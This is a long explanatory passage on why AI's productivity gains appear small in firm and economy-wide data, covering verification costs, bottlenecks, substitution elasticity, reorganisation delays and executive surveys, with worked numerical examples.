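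How carefully employees check AI output depends partly on who bears the consequences of a mistake. Suppose an AI-written report has a 10% chance of containing an error that would cost the firm $1,000, and checking for it takes an hour of an analyst's time, worth $50. The expected loss is $100, so the firm would want her to check. But if missing the error would bring her nothing worse than an awkward email, she may prefer not to. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this choice. In the model, a small difference in how well two workers can check may lead one to check carefully and the other to hand over nearly everything to AI. The second worker can become less valuable to the employer even if the AI makes her more likely to succeed at the basic task.

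Errors that a worker misses in AI output become someone else's work. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that estimates based on average time saved per task overstate the gain to an organisation when AI only moves work from the writer to whoever reviews or corrects the text. Surveys of AI users have the same weakness. A worker asked how many extra hours she would have needed without AI can subtract the time she spent checking, but she may never learn how long a colleague spent correcting her errors.

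In 2025, BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed American employees to estimate the cost of "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but is of little use. According to Fortune (2025), 40% of 1,150 employees had received some in the previous month. Recipients spent nearly two hours dealing with each case, at a cost of $186 per employee per month. BetterUp reports on its website that employees considered 15.4% of the work they received to be workslop.

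The two-hour figure is misleading on its own because the recipient would have spent most of that time on the work anyway. Liebscher, a researcher, told AB magazine that each case took only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI. Counting only those extra minutes reduces the monthly cost from $186 to about $31.

A similar calculation gives a rough estimate of the time lost across the economy. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38% of US desk workers had received workslop and spent an estimated 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. That is about 2% of a recipient's working time, or 0.8% of the time of all desk workers. If only a sixth of that time is extra work, the loss is little more than 0.1%, compared with time savings of 2.2% for the whole workforce. These surveys cover different people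 and periods, but on this evidence workslop cancels only a small part of the gain.

Workday's *The Workslop Crisis* gives a much higher estimate of rework, about four hours for every ten gained. Workday sells software to personnel and finance departments. Its figure seems to include the time people spend correcting AI output themselves, which some may already subtract when they estimate their savings. If nobody subtracts it, the 2.2% would fall to about 1.3%.

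### Longer working hours

AI might also lead people to work more. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied diaries in which Americans recorded a day's activities in 15-minute intervals between 2004 and 2023. They treated occupations as more exposed to AI if their tasks more closely resembled the content of AI patents, and they left out the technology industry. After the release of ChatGPT, work hours rose in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, by 3.75 hours a week for an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure compared with one at the 25th. Leisure fell, especially time spent relaxing, socialising and travelling.

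Jiang and colleagues suggest that people may work longer because each hour produces more, because AI helps employers monitor them, or because they lack the bargaining power to take the gain as free time. In support of the monitoring explanation, they found that when people began working from home during the pandemic, hours rose more in jobs exposed to AI monitoring. The increase was also larger where a few employers dominated local hiring.

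Generative AI is unlikely to have caused an increase of 3.75 hours. At the end of 2024, a year after the diaries end, it assisted only 4.1% of American work hours, or about 1.6 hours of a 40-hour week. Workers in exposed occupations also do not necessarily use AI, and office occupations differ from others in many ways, including how they recovered from the pandemic. Dillon and colleagues found less evening email in a randomised comparison, and they cite research on Denmark that found no measurable effect of chatbots on working hours.

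Longer hours would raise total output, but not necessarily output per hour. If the analyst writes 11 reports in 44 hours instead of 10 in 40, her firm produces more, but her output per hour stays the same.

### Why employees may keep the gain

Most office workers earn the same whether they finish their work on Thursday or Friday. If the analyst tells her manager that she now needs only 36 hours, next month's target may be 11 reports for the same pay. Suh and Oh think such fixed workloads explain why people in their survey worked less instead of producing more. A freelancer paid by the report has an incentive to produce more, at least while clients want more reports. Customer-support agents often can't take the saved time off, because the next customer is already waiting. This may be one reason studies of support centres find gains in output so readily.

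Managers often cannot see how much time AI saves, because an employee who uses it may hand in the same number of reports as before. According to the University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, 61% of employees in a survey had avoided revealing that they used AI, and 55% had presented AI-generated material as their own. Employees may fear that disclosing their use of AI will bring them more work or make others think less of them. Choudhuri and colleagues cite studies in which people who disclosed it lost others' trust or seemed less competent.

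Employers could reward results, but AI may make that more expensive. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. Suppose an analyst writes a report that is worth $150 to the firm if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. The report is always right if she works carefully, and right 60% of the time if she makes minimal effort. The firm cannot observe her effort, so it pays only for a correct report. She will take another job unless this one leaves her at least $20 better off than if she did no work.

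| | Before AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost to the analyst of careful work | $50 | $45 |
| Cost to the analyst of minimal effort | $20 | $5 |
| Pay needed to make careful work worthwhile | $75 | $100 |
| Firm's profit from careful work | $75 | $50 |
| Firm's average profit from minimal effort | $50 | $65 |

Before AI, the firm has to pay $75 for a correct report. The analyst then gains $25 after the cost of careful work, and on average the same amount with minimal effort (60% of $75, minus $20). With AI, minimal effort is so easy that the firm must pay $100 to make careful work equally attractive. It earns more by accepting minimal effort and paying less. The average value of a report falls from $150 to $90, the firm's profit falls from $75 to $65, and the analyst's gain falls from $25 to $20. Both would be better off without AI, but the firm cannot easily stop the analyst from using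 AI if it cannot tell whether she does.

The dollar amounts are invented, and Fahn and colleagues offer a theory, not evidence that firms have reacted this way. The result also depends on their assumption about careful work. An AI tool that found errors in reports could make careful work easier instead, and the firm would then need to pay less for it.

Workloads also change over time. A manager who learns that an analyst can finish ten reports in 36 hours can ask for 11, or leave a post empty when someone on the team resigns. The saved time would then show up in productivity statistics, perhaps years after the analyst began finishing early.

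## How the slower steps in a process limit the gain

Even if employees spend all the time they save on more work, output usually rises by much less than the gain on the task, because most products take several steps and AI speeds up only some of them. To deliver a manual, a translation agency agrees the terminology with the client, translates the text, edits it, lays it out and gets the client's approval. Say this takes ten hours of work, three of them for translating. If an AI tool doubles the speed of translating, the manual takes eight and a half hours, and the agency can deliver about 18% more manuals with the same staff.

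### The speed-up formula

The general rule is:

> overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of working time that AI affects, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. For the agency, s is 0.3 and k is 2, so the speed-up is 1/(0.7 + 0.15), or 1.18. If the tool translated instantly, s/k would be zero and the speed-up would be 1/0.7, or 1.43, so the tool could raise the agency's output by at most 43%.

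| Share of time AI affects | Extra output if that part is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 18% | 37% | 43% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 426% | 900% |

In most of the table, increasing the share of the work that the tool speeds up raises output more than making the tool faster. Each further improvement to the same step also adds less. Once translating takes 1.5 hours out of 8.5, doubling its speed again saves only 45 minutes and raises output by just under 10%.

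The formula assumes that people can move to the slower steps. An agency with ten staff, three of whom translate, gains nothing at first from faster translation, because the other seven can't handle more manuals than before. Translated pages wait to be edited. If one translator retrains to do the other work, output rises by 14%.

The steps that AI doesn't speed up help explain some of the small gains in workplace trials. Alibaba's support agents spent about 7% of each chat identifying the customer's problem, so an assistant that did this instantly could have shortened chats by only about 7%. Imas points out that a programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review the code. These other steps may even take longer if a team hasn't adapted them to AI's output.

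### When every step has to go right

Unreliable steps can be bottlenecks too. The economist Michael Kremer named his O-ring theory of production (1993) after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart shortly after launch in 1986. In the theory's simplest form, expected output depends on the probabilities of doing each step correctly, multiplied together.

If a product works only when all ten steps are done right, and workers get each step right 95% of the time, about 60% of the products work. An AI tool that makes one step perfect raises this to 63%. A tool that makes the step faster but gets it right only 80% of the time lowers it to 50%, and the lost products may well be worth more than the time saved. Reliability is also worth more in a firm that does everything else well. Raising one step from 95% to 100% adds about three working products per hundred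 if workers get the other nine right 95% of the time, but fewer than one if they get those right only 80% of the time. Kremer's model assumes that nobody repairs mistakes, so it overstates the losses in firms such as translation agencies, which employ editors to repair them.

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI that carries out several steps in a row. A data scientist might ask it to fetch the data, analyse them and draft a report. Checking only the report saves time, but the AI has to get all three steps right. If it fails, the data scientist asks again. The expected human time is therefore the time for one check divided by the probability that the whole chain succeeds.

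One of their examples has four steps, two that suit AI and two that don't. A suitable step takes 8 minutes by hand. Checking the AI's attempt takes 6 minutes, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time, so using it takes 6/0.7, or 8.6 minutes on average, which is slower than working by hand. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, however, the AI can do both before a single 6-minute check. It gets both right 49% of the time, so the pair takes 12.2 minutes on average instead of 16. The unsuitable steps take 6 minutes each, so the whole process falls from 28 minutes to 24.2, and output per hour rises by about 15%. If an unsuitable step separates the two suitable ones, the firm does best to use no AI, even though the AI and the steps are the same.

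The same example shows why a better model may bring no gain for a while. Raising the AI's success rate on the suitable steps from 50% to 60% changes nothing, because people still do the work faster by hand. Just above 61%, handing the pair to the AI becomes faster. Demirer and colleagues suggest that such thresholds could help explain why productivity gains from a new technology arrive late.

They also looked for this pattern in actual use of AI, combining exposure ratings with records of the tasks people use Claude for. Among business processes with the same share of exposed steps, people used AI for fewer of those steps when they were scattered. The result also held for occupations, although a language model had to supply the usual order of the tasks. This is decent evidence that the order of work affects where people use AI, but it doesn't show how much time they save.

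### How easily one task can replace another

The agency can't make up for missing page layout with more translation, but other tasks are easier to substitute for one another. Economists measure how easily firms can substitute one task for another with the elasticity of substitution. If one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another and firms respond by using 3% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is about 0.3. They use more of the cheaper task but spend less on it in total. With an elasticity of one, the extra use exactly offsets the lower price, so the task's share of spending stays the same. Above one, its share rises.

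Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a large set of tasks with an elasticity (σ) below one:

> output = (sum over all tasks of quantity^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is below one, both exponents are negative, so a task that AI performs in unlimited quantity adds zero to the sum. The scarce tasks, called "weak links", then determine the total. The next table applies the formula to an economy in which AI speeds up tasks that make up 30% of costs and workers can move freely to the other tasks.

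| Elasticity of substitution | Extra output if AI makes the tasks twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 18% | 37% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 48% | 66% |
| 1 | 23% | 100% | unlimited |
| 2 | 30% | 270% | unlimited |

The elasticity matters little for gains of the size found in trials, but a great deal for forecasts in which AI becomes many times faster than people. This is one reason economists and AI researchers can agree about today's tools and still disagree sharply about 2040.

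Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. There is no direct estimate of it, so they rely on studies of how easily firms replace workers with equipment. One review of those studies puts the average at 0.3, and some recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. These figures should be an upper limit for tasks, because firms also respond to cheaper equipment by using it for new tasks.

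Their other evidence comes from computers. The share of US business income that goes to owners of information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though chips had become far more powerful. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as expected with an elasticity below one. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Software is about 2% of American GDP, and by the speed-up formula, unlimited free software would add only about 2% to output if people used it as they do now.

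That last condition is a strong one. Jones and Tonetti themselves find that past growth came mainly from giving machines more tasks, rather than from making them better at the tasks they already did. They estimate that 87% of American business TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. The exact figure is uncertain because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks were automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic".

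### Baumol's cost disease

The same problem appears between whole industries. In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes four musicians as long to play as it did when the composer wrote it. Factories, meanwhile, produce far more per worker. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they would find other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. When an industry's productivity rises quickly, its products become cheaper and, unless people buy a lot more of them, its share of spending shrinks. The slower industries then have more weight in national productivity growth.

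In a hypothetical economy, people spend 20% of their money on services such as software and bookkeeping, in which AI raises productivity by 10% a year. They spend the other 80% on things like restaurant meals, child care and building work, where productivity grows by 1%. National productivity growth starts at 2.8% a year. If people go on buying the same mix, software and bookkeeping make up less than 10% of spending after ten years, and national growth falls to 1.9% even though productivity in each industry is still growing as fast as before.

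Services that become cheaper can keep their share if customers buy much more of them. The share of computers even rose in the late 1990s before it began to fall. For AI, the outcome depends partly on how many new uses people find for cheap text, code and analysis, and partly on whether AI starts to help much with cooking, caring and building, where few workers use it now.

### Limited demand and contests for a fixed prize

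An accountant who can prepare tax returns twice as fast won't have more returns to prepare if she already serves everyone in town who wants an accountant. The gain to the economy then depends on what she does with the time she saves, or on where her assistant finds another job. That move may take years, and until then the saved time adds nothing to output.

Books show how supply can grow much faster than people's capacity to use it. Imas summarises a study by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. The time people had for reading did not triple. Readers still benefited from the extra titles, because the 1,000 best new books each month in a category were better than before, although the top 100 were not. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that readers' benefit from the market could eventually rise by 25–50%, which is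 sizeable but far less than the growth in titles.

When people compete for a fixed prize, their individual gains from AI can cancel out. If AI lets every job applicant send six times as many applications, employers receive six times as many and still fill the same number of jobs. Productivity statistics leave out the unpaid time applicants spend searching but count the extra hours recruiters spend reading, so measured output per hour could fall slightly. Better applications might still help if they led to better matches, though employers learn less from a well-written letter when every applicant can produce one.

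Advertising is also partly a contest for customers, so experiments can exaggerate the benefit of AI. For example, two cafés might split a fixed number of coffee drinkers equally until one gets an AI tool for its adverts and takes ten customers a day from the other. An experiment comparing them would find a difference of twenty customers a day, although total sales haven't changed. If both cafés get the tool, each returns to its original number of customers.

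Real markets are less extreme, because some adverts tell people about things they want and wouldn't otherwise have found. Imas cites online retail experiments in which customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16% and AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2%. Some of those sales were probably new, and some would have gone to another seller. If most would have gone to another seller, national output rises by much less than 16% of the sales affected.

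### From code to finished software

Programming has unusually good records of the difference between doing a step faster and delivering more. Among the GitHub programmers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, finished releases rose much less than commits. Cui's workplace trial of Copilot gives more detail on the steps in between. According to Imas, commits rose by 14%, about half as much as pull requests. Developers with Copilot also ran 38% more builds, which turn code into a program that can run, and the share of builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points. They may have been trying out the AI's suggestions to see what worked, in which case counting builds would exaggerate the gain.

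Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code raises the same question. A reader in the online discussion of Kwa's estimate pointed out that if programmers used to spend half their time on other work, and every useful piece of code still requires just as much of that work, code output can at most double. An eightfold increase therefore means that AI has also reduced the other work, or that much of the new code would not have been worth writing before. Someone in the discussion suggested that teams now test more ideas in code because it takes little effort, but find good ideas about as often as before. If so, the extra tests are useful, but the number of good products need not rise eightfold with the amount of code.

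### Research at AI companies

AI companies have good models, skilled users and a strong incentive to remove their own bottlenecks, so their research departments are a favourable case. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a study of how its researchers use coding agents. It estimated how often agents completed the tasks researchers gave them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports some of the results:

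| Type of work | Period | Completed without human help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | August to mid-October | 25% |
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | March → October | 23% → 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | March → October | 13% → 35% |

A training run, in which a model learns from data, often takes weeks. The improvement since March is large, but OpenAI cautioned that some of it may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

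The difference between 79% and 25% matters because a new model needs both kinds of work. Suppose a project takes ten hours of monitoring and ten hours of writing serving code. If agents complete 79% of the monitoring and 25% of the serving code, people still work 9.6 hours, 7.5 of them on serving code. This roughly doubles output per hour of human work, before counting the time people spend on instructions, checks and failed attempts. Raising success on serving code from 25% to 50% would save another 2.5 hours, more than the 2.1 hours saved by perfect monitoring.

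Agents' activity has grown much faster than their apparent value. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October. But OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If a team of six with agents is worth as much to them as a team of ten without, agents raise output per person by about 67%. That is a large gain, but much smaller than it would be if each day of agent work replaced a day of human work. The question was hypothetical, and people may value a colleague for reasons other than output.

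The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and agents' poor judgement about research, which suggests that judgement is a remaining bottleneck. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Computing power may be another constraint, since the median researcher would have given up a smaller share of it (30%) than of the team's staff.

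METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also provides some evidence on the pace of research as a whole. Researchers spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

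By Anthropic's own measure, described by The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, meaning that it did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. If that work had taken no human time, the speed-up formula would give a gain of 35%. If research really is going almost twice as fast, AI must also be helping a lot with the work that people still lead, or something else is contributing.

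### Whether the bottlenecks last

The speed-up formula assumes that the slow steps stay the same, but firms can move people to them, use AI there too, or redesign the process to remove the slow steps.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, for example, tested a redesigned process. Two radiologists normally examine every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to a new one, in which software assessed each image first and usually only one radiologist then examined those it rated low-risk. With the new procedure, radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, according to Imas. It removed many of the second readings, so radiologists didn't need to read any single image faster. The women still had to come to a clinic for imaging, so the total cost of screening presumably fell by much less than 44%.

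Agents can also remove handovers between people. A marketing manager who wants to know which customers cancelled last month might wait three days for an analyst to write a query that takes twenty minutes. If an agent writes it, the analyst saves twenty minutes and the manager saves three days. OpenAI reports that its non-technical staff regularly use Codex for coding and data analysis outside their job descriptions, and that the number of non-developers using it inside the company has grown twelvefold since August 2025. In May 2026, more than 70% of Codex users gave it at least one task that would take a person over an hour. OpenAI sells Codex, and although its figures show that people are delegating longer pieces of work, they don't measure how much sooner projects finished.

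There is less independent evidence. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found studies in which open-source programmers with AI spent less time on project management and more on coding, which suggests that AI can reduce coordination work as well as be held back by it. METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop research there from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) treats this finding as a sign that much faster progress may be close in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The finding is weaker evidence about the wider economy, because builders, for example, have to wait for concrete to set and can't test a change in minutes as a software company can.

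Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that growth economists and people who expect AI to transform the economy within years disagree mainly about how far bottlenecks can be removed. Jones and Tonetti find that annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 assuming AI continues past patterns of automation, but reaches 13% by 2040 and eventually explodes assuming the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow, and mainly for that reason expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

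The formula helps explain how similar reasoning can produce such different forecasts. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, output per hour of human work rises tenfold, and if it does 99%, a hundredfold. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate much until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. Most of the economy is a long way from that point. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that traditional companies often changed little about how they organise work, even where AI had made individual employees more productive.

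## Reorganisation costs and the delay before firms benefit

Firms have to pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it. If a translation agency gives its translators an AI tool and changes nothing else, translated pages still have to wait for the same editors. To deliver many more translations, the agency may have to retrain some translators as editors, compile a glossary of each client's terms and agree with clients which texts a person must check in full. Staff translate fewer pages while they do this. Economists often compare this delay with the one that followed the arrival of electric motors in factories, where the largest gains took about forty years to appear.

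### Electric motors in factories built for steam

In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Machines had to stand near a shaft, even if that meant workers had to carry materials back and forth, and the walls had to be strong enough to support the shafts.

In *Computer and Dynamo*, a 1989 essay on the productivity puzzle of the time, the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. The light bulb dates from 1879, but according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting around 1900, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Electricity's share of factory power was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to *General Purpose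 Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

Factory owners often began by adding electric motors to their existing equipment. Each motor turned a shaft that drove a group of machines, so the layout of the factory hardly changed. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order the work was done. Materials moved through faster, and workers could alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

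Many owners waited to electrify because their factories, built for steam, still worked, and replacing them early would have lost money. Electricity from regional power companies did not become much cheaper until after about 1914. In the 1920s, firms were investing heavily in new plants anyway and could design them for electricity from the start.

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but from 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. David and Wright also found that industries that electrified more got more output from their capital, but they attribute the boom only partly to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages rose 50–70% relative to prices within a decade, so employers had good reason to hire more carefully and keep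 experienced workers. Henry Ford's assembly-line methods also spread in those years. The 1920s are therefore evidence that a technology can raise productivity after a long delay, but we can't tell from them how much of the boom electricity caused.

### Computers and new ways of working

The evidence from the 1990s is more detailed because economists could compare individual firms. Erik Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang studied large American companies and found that investors valued computers most in those that had also changed how they worked, for example by training staff and letting teams make more of their own decisions. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) cites the study's estimate that each dollar of computer equipment was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value.

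A firm's computers alone can't be worth $11.80 for every dollar they cost, since any competitor could buy the same ones for a dollar. The rest is probably the value of the training, procedures and software that the firm built around them, which a competitor can't simply buy. Economists call spending on these things intangible investment. The estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about $4 to $20. It could also be inflated because share prices were high in the late 1990s and because well-run firms may have bought more computers.

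### The productivity J-curve

Statisticians count a printer the agency buys as an investment. They count the week its staff spend compiling a glossary as hours of input, but usually record no output from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated how this affects measured TFP growth.

A complete account of a year's growth would include the uncounted investment as output and the intangible capital from earlier years as an input:

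> growth in measured output + (I/Y) × g_I = contribution of measured inputs + (R/Y) × g_U + true TFP growth

- Y is measured output.
- I is the value of the intangible investment that statisticians do not count, and g_I is its growth rate.
- R is what the existing intangible capital earns in a year, and g_U is the growth rate of that capital.

Official TFP growth leaves out both intangible terms, so the error is:

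> measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (R/Y) × g_U − (I/Y) × g_I

The investment term lowers measured TFP growth because staff are making something that isn't counted as output. The capital term raises it because the glossary helps to produce translations but isn't counted as an input. When a new technology arrives, investment usually grows quickly while there is little finished capital in use, so measured growth is too low. Later, investment levels off or falls while the finished capital contributes to output, so measured growth is too high. A graph of this error over time dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

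Suppose a translation agency has value added of $1,000,000 a year, and its staff and equipment stay the same for two years. AI makes the work more efficient, which adds $20,000 each year. In year 1, staff also spend time worth $60,000 on training and glossaries. In year 2, they go back to translating, and the training and glossaries bring in an extra $20,000.

| Thousands of dollars | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
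| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured value added | 1,000 | 960 | 1,060 |
| Training and glossaries, not counted | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| All output | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,060 |
| Measured TFP growth | – | −4.0% | +10.4% |
| True TFP growth | – | +2.0% | +2.1% |

In year 1 the agency looks 4% less productive, although it has become 2% more productive. The formula gives the same error of 6 percentage points, because I × g_I is the change in uncounted investment, $60,000, or 6% of the previous year's measured output. In year 2 that investment falls by $60,000 and intangible capital earns $20,000 more, so measured growth is too high by $80,000 out of $960,000, or 8.3 percentage points.

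If the agency instead spent $60,000 every year, just enough to replace outdated knowledge, neither the investment nor the capital would grow. Measured TFP growth would be correct, even though statisticians would still miss $60,000 of output a year.

In later versions of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the true level of American TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, mostly because of investment that accompanied software. The wider gap in 2017 means that official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. This correction is small compared with the slowdown in labour productivity growth after 2004, which was well over a percentage point. The researchers described the effect of AI at that time as small but growing.

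### Industrial AI in American manufacturing

The J-curve formula assumes that reorganisation creates something worth what it cost, but real firms may get nothing in return for some of the output they lose. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, studied this with Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses, including surveys on AI use in 2017 and 2021. The surveys came before ChatGPT, and the AI was mostly used for tasks such as inspecting products with cameras or predicting machine failures.

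McElheran and colleagues found that plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity than otherwise similar plants. When they compared firms with their own past, they found a loss of about 2% between 2012 and 2017 for the same difference in AI use.

A third estimate is far larger. McElheran and colleagues compared plants whose managers said that a lack of AI expertise had held them back with plants whose managers did not. They assumed that this expertise affected productivity only by making a plant more likely to use AI, which let them estimate the effect of AI on plants that adopted it because they had the expertise. They estimated that TFP at these plants fell by about 44%. The figure applies to roughly 3% of the sample, and they do not consider it typical. It is hard to believe even for that group, and the evidence for a small initial loss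 is better. A manager with AI expertise may run a plant differently in other ways, and an earlier version of the study put the loss at around 60 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*.

It isn't clear how long the loss lasts, because the surveys didn't record when each firm started using AI. Firms that adopted it between 2012 and 2017 were still less productive on average in 2017. Over the next four years, firms that used AI in 2017 grew faster than others in sales, employment and output per worker, so recovery seems to take years. The comparison leaves out firms that closed before 2021, some of which may have closed because their AI projects failed. Firms that grew faster after a loss also may not have overtaken their competitors.

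Younger businesses recovered best. Among younger plants, those whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had about 2% more growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. Firms trying to enter new markets lost less at first, probably because they could spread the cost of AI over more sales. McElheran told MIT Sloan that firms with good digital records also have an easier time, since AI can learn from their past data.

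Plants at least 25 years old lost the most. After adopting AI, many of them dropped management practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers. McElheran and colleagues estimate that this explains about half of the older plants' loss. They also found that plants using AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. They conclude that the loss mainly reflects real disruption, not measurement error. Even if statisticians counted all training time as investment, they would still find that a factory had become worse at managing its production.

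However, the productivity loss at plants that use AI may overstate the loss to the firms that own them. In firms with several plants, plants without AI became more productive when other plants in the firm adopted it. The estimated gain is 40%, but it relies on the same method as the 44% loss and deserves the same caution.

### What firms report about generative AI

Generative AI is too new for a similar record of losses and recovery, so most of the evidence comes from surveys of executives. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues also asked executives in their four-country survey how AI of all kinds had affected sales per employee over the previous three years. Eighty-nine per cent reported no effect, and the average gain was 0.29%.

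American executives reported a gain of less than 0.3%, although American workers say they save about 2% of their hours. Some of the difference may be time that employees keep for themselves. Executives may also overlook a gain of 0.5%, or tick "no impact" because the next option covers everything up to 5%.

The same executives expect much more from the next three years, with an average gain of 1.4%.

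| Country | Expected productivity gain from AI over three years |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 2.3% |
| Britain | 1.9% |
| Germany | 0.9% |
| Australia | 0.9% |

Even so, 60% of all the executives expect no effect. The American and British executives have predicted their firms' overall sales well, but predicting the effect of a new technology is harder.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey of finance chiefs that Imas summarised. The researchers asked 734 executives about output per worker. They also asked about revenue and employment, which can be used to check the answers on output per worker.

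| Change in 2025 that executives attributed to AI | Fewer than 500 employees | 500 or more employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output per worker | +1.7% | +2.1% |
| Revenue | +0.5% | +1.0% |
| Employment | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If employment did not change, revenue per worker rose by only 0.5–1.0%, a third to a half of the productivity gain executives perceived. Baslandze and colleagues think that revenue lags productivity and that some of the gain is better quality that customers do not yet pay for. Firms may also have cut prices, or executives may be too optimistic about output. The survey can't separate these explanations, and its revenue figures are also executives' estimates, not numbers from company accounts.

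For the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), Aakash Kalyani, Serdar Ozkan and Nicholas Sullivan used a language model to classify sentences from about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls held between 2000 and 2025, in which listed companies discussed their results with investors. The share of sentences about productivity that also mentioned AI rose from 1.5% at the end of 2022 to 15.6% three years later, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*. About 95% of the sentences that mentioned both were about future gains, compared with 74% of the productivity sentences that did not mention AI.

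Executives want to impress investors, so their optimism is weak evidence of future gains. The share of their AI talk that concerns the future is more informative. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fed study*, a Fortune article, that this share has stayed at about 95% since 2023. If many companies had begun to benefit, their executives would presumably have boasted about it. Companies that speak well of AI have at least raised their spending on research and equipment, so their optimism is more than talk.

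Two surveys show some signs of gains at ordinary firms. In the British part of their survey, Yotzov and colleagues found that firms with faster productivity growth in 2025 were more likely to use AI, although successful firms may simply be more willing to try new tools. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that businesses in and around Missouri said AI was helping them produce more with the staff they had. Neither survey followed the same firms through a loss and a recovery, as the manufacturing study tried to do.

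### Whether a J-curve can excuse any missing gain

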